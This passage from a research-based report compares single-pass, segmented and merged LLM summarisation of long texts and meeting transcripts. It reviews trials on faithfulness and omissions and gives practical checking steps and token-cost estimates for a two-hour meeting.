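The novels average about 121,000 tokens, so Claude 3 Opus usually received a whole book at once, while GPT-4 received it in about 59 pieces. Claude's lead could come from the larger segments or from being a better model. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo are a slightly closer comparison because they belong to the same model family. Their claims were about equally faithful despite very different segment sizes, which suggests that segment size wasn't decisive.

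The models with large segments made fewer chronological errors, but one of them, Claude, gave too much weight to the end of the book in at least 20% of its summaries.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether language models could replace the readers, using 723 claims about seven of the books. The best checker, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in its prompt, had an F1 score of 0.58 for detecting unfaithful claims. F1 has a maximum of 1 and is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful) and recall (the share of unfaithful claims that are flagged). GPT-4-Turbo scored only 0.25 when given passages found by a keyword search.

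About half of the unfaithful claims the researchers analysed required indirect reasoning to refute. A checker that looks at one passage at a time will probably miss many such errors, so the MiniCheck and AlignScore results warrant caution. These checkers date from early 2024. The newer judges in OmniCSEval are better, but nobody appears to have repeated the merging trials with them.

### Letting overlapping windows vote

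SliSum, a method published in 2024, provides the main evidence for segmenting. It divides an article into overlapping windows, so that each passage appears in several, and an LLM summarises each window. SliSum then groups statements about the same point and keeps the majority version. The method made summaries of news and scientific articles more faithful with LLaMA-2, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, but newer models have long since replaced all three.

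Voting gives segmenting an advantage that ordinary merging lacks. Suppose each window's summary has a 10% chance of misstating a point, and three windows cover it. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, or lower if two wrong windows contain different errors, but the model has to process each passage about three times. A single-pass system could also write several summaries of the whole text and take a vote among them, so the gain may come more from repetition than from segmenting.

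In a conversation, errors in neighbouring windows may not be independent. Suppose three windows contain Tom's offer to ring the builder, and one of them ends before Lena takes over the job. The other two summaries will probably name Lena, and the vote will correct the mistake. But suppose the group chooses 14 May for the open day and changes the date an hour later. If every window that contains the first decision ends before the change, all their summaries will give 14 May, and voting will make the wrong date look more reliable.

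### Extracting facts from segments

No 2026 trial on written texts appears to compare the faithfulness of segmented and single-pass summaries. The nearest recent evidence, *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026), concerns omissions. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 US civil rights cases of about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. It compared their summaries with expert-written ones, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date and any settlement.

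Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score. About 67% of the checklist information in its summaries matched the expert summaries, but it included only 55% of what the experts had recorded. The gap between these two figures was at least ten percentage points for ten of the 12 models, which Dou and colleagues interpret as a sign that omission is a bigger problem than hallucination. OmniCSEval found the same imbalance in meeting summaries.

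When a model instead went through the case documents chunk by chunk and filled in the checklist, recall was on average 28 points higher than in the top models' summaries. Part of that gain must come from the format, because a checklist can hold more than a short narrative. The result supports using segments to collect facts, but it doesn't show that a summary written from those facts would contain fewer false statements.

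### What carries over to conversations

Rewriting probably does similar damage in summaries of conversation transcripts, because a model can distort a correct statement from any kind of text. The document sets and the German rulings are within the normal length range for meetings, so length doesn't prevent those findings from applying. The results above 100,000 tokens matter mainly for day-long hearings or a series of meetings summarised together.

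Cutting up a conversation is likely to do more harm than cutting up these written texts, which had natural boundaries between documents, sections or paragraphs. If merging lowers faithfulness even when the pieces make sense by themselves, it could lower faithfulness further in conversations, where the pieces may not.

Segmenting might help more with meetings than with written texts, because meetings include small talk, repetition and abandoned proposals, while articles and rulings contain little irrelevant material. Cohen and colleagues saw a model mix unrelated remarks into an action item, and a smaller segment would give it fewer remarks to confuse. The trials on written texts could not measure this benefit.

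A published text may also have been in a model's training data. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text of 25 well-known books with summaries they wrote without the text. Those written from the full text were usually better, but for some works, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, those written without it often were. Prior training on a book could hide errors from either procedure, and a model has no such training on a private meeting. Ou and Lapata, and Kim and colleagues, reduced this problem by choosing recent books. The court files may have been in Llama 3.1's training data, because they come from a collection published in 2022, two years before the model.

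In all the trials of merging, a model rewrote the segment summaries into one text. Minutes don't need this step, since readers may be content with a separate summary under each topic heading. Joining the summaries unchanged avoids the rewriting that seems to have caused much of the loss, but none of the merging trials included this method, so their results are stronger evidence against merging than against segmenting. Lighter rewriting may also explain why plain segmenting did better in the QMSum trial by Ryu and colleagues, where software joined the window summaries and the model only tidied the result.

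## Choosing a procedure and checking the summary

A single pass is the best default when a large model can process the whole transcript. It costs the least and avoids the rewriting that seems to have lowered faithfulness in the merging trials. Segmenting the transcript makes more sense with a small model, or when readers need more detail than one summary usually contains.

In the table, "tested" means a trial compared the options, even if it used older models or an imperfect measure. "Inferred" means the recommendation follows from other findings.

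| Situation | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript exceeds the context window | Segments | Tested on meetings against truncated transcripts, with mixed ROUGE results |
| Large model, brief summary | Single pass | Tested on articles and court rulings; inferred for meetings |
| Small model, long meeting | Segments, joined with little rewriting | Tested on QMSum, with an LLM's ratings |
| Detailed minutes | Segment summaries under separate headings | Tested: people rated joined summaries more complete than condensed ones |
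| A false statement does more harm | Extract facts from the whole transcript, rate their importance, then write | Tested on meetings with GPT-4o and an LLM judge |
| A missing point does more harm | Extract facts from each segment, using a checklist | Inferred from a trial on court cases |
| Decisions may change during the meeting | Single pass, then a search for reversals | Inferred |
| Segments are necessary | Cut between turns, never within one | Tested with BART, using word-overlap and similarity scores |

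The evidence on small models conflicts. Segmenting improved the ratings of their meeting summaries, but merging worsened one small model's press releases about court rulings. The recommendation in the table is therefore to join the summaries with little rewriting.

### Weighing false statements against missing ones

In a project task list, a missing task may do more harm than a wrong detail that the task's owner would notice. But in the minutes of a disciplinary hearing, one invented admission could be worse than several omissions.

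Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026), who work on Cisco's Webex meeting software, give figures for this trade-off in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*. They compared three models on 114 meetings, using the same prompts for each model. The figures are averages per summary, and each meeting had about 26 reference points.

| Model | Claims | Claims marked inaccurate | Reference points missed |
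|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28.2 | 12.1 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 37.3 | 16.1 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.5 | 18.0 | 1.2 |

GPT-5.1 missed about four fewer points than GPT-4.1 mini but made about six more claims that the judges marked inaccurate. By these counts, GPT-5.1 is the better choice only if a missing point does at least 1.5 times as much harm as an inaccurate claim. Someone choosing between a single pass and segments could count both kinds of error in a sample of summaries from each and do the same calculation.

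The counts of inaccurate claims are probably much too high. The judges compared each claim with reference points, mostly written by models, instead of the transcript, so a true detail missing from those points could count as inaccurate. The trade-off is also avoidable. Zhong and colleagues later tested GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini on 56 of the meetings, and GPT-5.4 had the highest average scores for both accuracy and coverage.

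### Topic chapters as a way to navigate

Dividing a meeting into topic chapters can help readers even if it doesn't make the summary more accurate. Asthana and colleagues interviewed seven people, and six found the chapter view useful as a quick overview. One skipped a discussion of a poster session to get to the analysis. Three noticed errors in the chapters but could still use the chapters to recall the meeting. But four people found the chapters slower than a plain list for finding tasks.

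A model can summarise the whole transcript in a single pass, and a separate step can then add chapter headings and times, so the chapters don't need separate summaries. With this procedure, a misplaced chapter break makes the reader scroll a little but doesn't affect the summary.

Some meeting software also treats chapters as a navigation feature. Microsoft's *Intelligent recap*, an undated guide to Teams, describes chapters as a way to jump to part of a recording and attributes only the notes and tasks to a GPT model. In the guide, Microsoft says that Teams places chapter boundaries using keywords from the transcript or slides shared through PowerPoint Live, but doesn't say whether the GPT model writes its notes one chapter at a time. The University of Colorado Boulder describes a similar Zoom feature, "smart chapters", as a way to divide cloud recordings.

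A topic that comes up again gets a second chapter, so someone who opens only the first chapter on the open day would miss the later change of date. Asthana and colleagues suggest linking chapters on the same topic, which would help if the change appears under the right heading.

### Linking statements to the transcript

With any procedure, each statement in the summary can be linked to the relevant utterances. The model can cite numbered turns as it writes, or the evidence can be found afterwards. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes a tool that splits a summary into sentences and then into claims, searches the sources for similar sentences, and has a model judge each claim against them. The tool is designed for sets of documents, and in a conversation its similarity search could miss a later correction.

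Google Meet's automatic notes have included timestamps since February 2025, and clicking one opens the transcript at that moment (Google, 2025). For in-person meetings, the software now saves the notes, action items and full transcript in one document (Google, *Take notes with me for in person meetings is now available*, 2026). These features make the notes easier to check, but they aren't evidence that the notes are accurate.

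Readers need enough of the surrounding conversation to judge a statement. Three participants in Asthana and colleagues' study found that the few utterances shown were not enough and asked for the full transcript or the video.

Links from the summary to the transcript can't reveal what the summary leaves out. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a tool that also checks summaries of sworn testimony for omissions. An LLM first extracts the key facts from the testimony, each with its page and line numbers. The tool then lists the facts that the summary omits or covers only in part, and the user chooses which to add.

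Even a correct link shows only that somebody made a statement, not that it still held at the end of the meeting. For example, the statement that the open day will be on 14 May would link to the passage where everyone agreed to that date, even if they changed it later in the meeting.

### Searching for reversed decisions

Catching a reversal requires a separate search, and no trial appears to have tested such a search on meetings. A reasonable method is to list every decision, date and task in the summary with the turn it came from. A model then receives the list and the rest of the transcript, and quotes any later remark that might change, delay or cancel an item. A person reads the quotations and decides whether the summary needs correcting.

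The search has to cover everything after the decision, because a remark that changes the decision may not name the topic, as with the open day. For the same reason, the prompt should also ask for remarks whose subject is unclear. This will return some irrelevant quotations, but rejecting each one takes only a few seconds.

### A second pass for named errors

In *What's Wrong?*, Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2025) tested whether a model can find and then correct the errors in a finished summary. They collected 200 summaries of QMSum meetings. The summaries averaged 117 words and came from five models that could each process a whole meeting, including GPT-3.5 and three older systems. Human annotators marked nine types of error and found at least one in 169 of the summaries.

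GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version) then checked each summary for each type of error and explained its answers. One setup used a single prompt for all nine types, and the other used a separate prompt for each type. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing would score 50%.

| Error type | One prompt for all types | One prompt per type |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 71.6% | 96.0% |
| Missing topic | 76.6% | 90.4% |
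| Wrong speaker or reference | 59.2% | 90.1% |
| Incoherence | 63.3% | 89.9% |
| Language | 65.9% | 88.6% |
| Wrong order or logic | 63.4% | 87.4% |
| Irrelevant content | 59.2% | 80.7% |
| Missing detail | 63.3% | 75.8% |
| Hallucination | 59.0% | 72.3% |

Using a separate prompt for each type of error improved detection of every type, but GPT-4 Turbo still detected hallucinations less well than any other type. In a further test on a quarter of the flawed summaries, it answered that every one contained a hallucination, so its answers couldn't help a reviewer choose what to check. It was much better at detecting wrong speakers, which Kirstein and colleagues counted separately from hallucinations. Newer models may do better, but the researchers' advice to look for one type of error at a time is easy to follow with any model.

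In the second stage, GPT-4 Turbo revised the flawed summaries using its own explanations of the errors. A GPT-4 judge then ranked the versions of each summary, where a lower rank is better.

| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Original summary | 6.75 |
| New summary by GPT-4 Turbo | 4.84 |
| Original revised by GPT-4 Turbo, with the transcript but no list of errors | 4.82 |
| Human-written summary | 4.04 |
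| Original revised using the explanations | 3.75 |

Much of the improvement could come from using a stronger model, since a new summary by GPT-4 Turbo also ranked far above the original. The explanations seem to account for roughly one further place in the ranking. Revision also raised the judge's rating of informativeness from 2.15 to 3.14 on a five-point scale. The trial shows that revision made the summaries better overall, but the researchers didn't publish a count of hallucinations before and after, so it doesn't show whether the summaries became more faithful.

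Adding the transcript to the explanations worsened the average rank to 4.74, though it raised the informativeness rating to 3.36. Without the transcript, however, the reviser has no way to check whether a reported error is real and may "correct" a true statement. Repeating the process up to ten times sometimes improved the summaries further, mostly by filling in omissions, but some rounds made them worse and added repetition and hallucinations. One round, with a person approving each change, is probably safer.

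Another option is to check facts before writing the summary. This made little difference in the FRAME system with GPT-4o, but Kirstein and colleagues suggest it may matter more with weaker models or harder meetings.

### Marking uncertain passages

Software can also flag uncertain classifications for reviewers to check. *Meetalk* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sorts short pieces of transcript under the headings of the user's own minutes template, then writes each section from the pieces under its heading. Before sorting a piece, the system retrieves two similar passages that already have headings. If a language model judges that these passages don't match the piece, the heading appears in red with the words "[Not Sure]", and the user can change it.

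The marker therefore means that a passage may be under the wrong heading, not that a statement may be false. If the system sorts Tom's offer correctly but then overlooks Lena's reply, it won't mark the resulting error.

Eighteen people tried Meetalk on recordings from a setting they knew, such as legal consultations or company pitches. They also wrote minutes using a separate transcription service and GPT-4o. With Meetalk they took 33.9% less time on average and gave higher ratings out of 5 for trust (4.78 against 2.89), accuracy (4.00 against 2.89) and completeness (3.56 against 2.94).

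These ratings don't show whether the markers helped, because nobody used a version of Meetalk without them. Meetalk's minutes were also between 1.6 and 5.6 times as long. Chen and colleagues did not count unsupported statements. Trust rose more than perceived accuracy, which could be a problem if it leads people to check less.

### What a person should check

Checking everything takes a long time. The annotators in Kirstein and colleagues' study spent an average of 37 minutes on each short summary. Someone with less time should start with names, numbers, decisions and tasks, because readers are likely to act on them.

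Models often assign tasks to the wrong person. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the transcription company Otter.ai, tested this on 238 simulated meetings with synthetic speech. Each system transcribed the audio and wrote the summary and tasks, first using only the audio, and then also using emails, slides, a list of names, samples of each person's voice and its own notes on earlier meetings.

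| System | Measure | Audio only | With extra material |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, including GPT-5.5 | Tasks with the right person | 48.5% | 69.0% |
| OpenAI, including GPT-5.5 | Numbers and dates in the transcript | 68.0% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro | Tasks with the right person | 6.9% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro | Numbers and dates in the transcript | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The task scores for the two systems aren't comparable, because only OpenAI's system got credit for partly correct names. The meetings in the collection average only 16 minutes, so the scores are weak evidence about long ones. But even with the extra material, about a third of the tasks were listed with the wrong person, which is a good reason to check every name on a task list.

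Some errors are already in the transcript. In one meeting, the OpenAI system transcribed "pacs.008", the name of a banking standard, as "PAX eight". The reviewer should therefore check important names and numbers against the recording or the slides, or with someone who was there.

The University of Rochester's *Zoom AI Companion* guidance requires the meeting's host to review the summary before saving or distributing it, and to check that it records tasks accurately and assigns them to the right people.

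### A two-hour meeting, step by step

Suppose eight people talk for two hours and produce a transcript of 16,000 words. At 0.75 words per token, that is about 21,300 tokens. If there are 1,000 turns, and the speaker label and timestamp for each turn take five tokens together, the total is about 26,300. This would fill about a fifth of GPT-4o's 128,000-token window, so length alone doesn't require segmentation.

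Microsoft (2025) nevertheless advises Teams users to consider breaking up meetings of about two hours or more for speed and accuracy, but it gives no measurements. The advice may reflect how its software worked at the time.

With a limit of 2,500 words per segment, the transcript splits into seven segments of about 17 minutes each. The cuts should fall between turns, and between agenda items where possible. Repeating the last ten turns of each segment at the start of the next adds about 1,600 tokens. The table assumes 500 tokens for each segment summary and 1,000 for every other summary, and it excludes the instructions in the prompts.

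| Procedure | Model calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1 | 26,300 | 1,000 |
| Segment summaries joined unchanged | 7 | 27,900 | 3,500 |
| One merge | 8 | 31,400 | 4,500 |
| Hierarchical merging, in groups of up to four | 10 | 34,400 | 6,500 |
| Incremental updating, without compression | 7 | 33,900 | 7,000 |

Asking an LLM to find the topic boundaries adds another call and another 26,300 input tokens. Without that step, even hierarchical merging requires only about 30% more input tokens than a single pass, so the number of input tokens will rarely determine which procedure to use.

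Checking can use many more tokens. If each of Kirstein and colleagues' nine error types has its own prompt, the model reads about 158,000 tokens before it revises anything, because six of the prompts need the transcript. A user who finds this too much could run only the prompts for hallucinations, wrong speakers and missing topics, which would halve the number of tokens read.

With a large model, a single pass and separately generated chapter headings would suit this meeting. With a small model, seven summaries under their own headings would be a reasonable choice, if readers will accept about 2,600 words. The checks belong at these points:

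1. Before summarising, someone corrects the eight speaker labels and any misspelt names in the transcript.
2. If the transcript is in segments, they read a few turns on either side of the six cuts and move any cut that separates a question from its answer.
3. Before any merge, they check that each statement in the segment summaries cites a turn that supports it. Errors are harder to trace once a model has combined the summaries.
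4. After the final summary is ready, a model searches the transcript for later changes to each decision and task.
5. Someone who attended checks the names, numbers, decisions and tasks, then approves the summary.

If the summary contains 15 such items and each takes a minute, the last step takes 15 minutes, compared with the 16 person-hours spent in the meeting.
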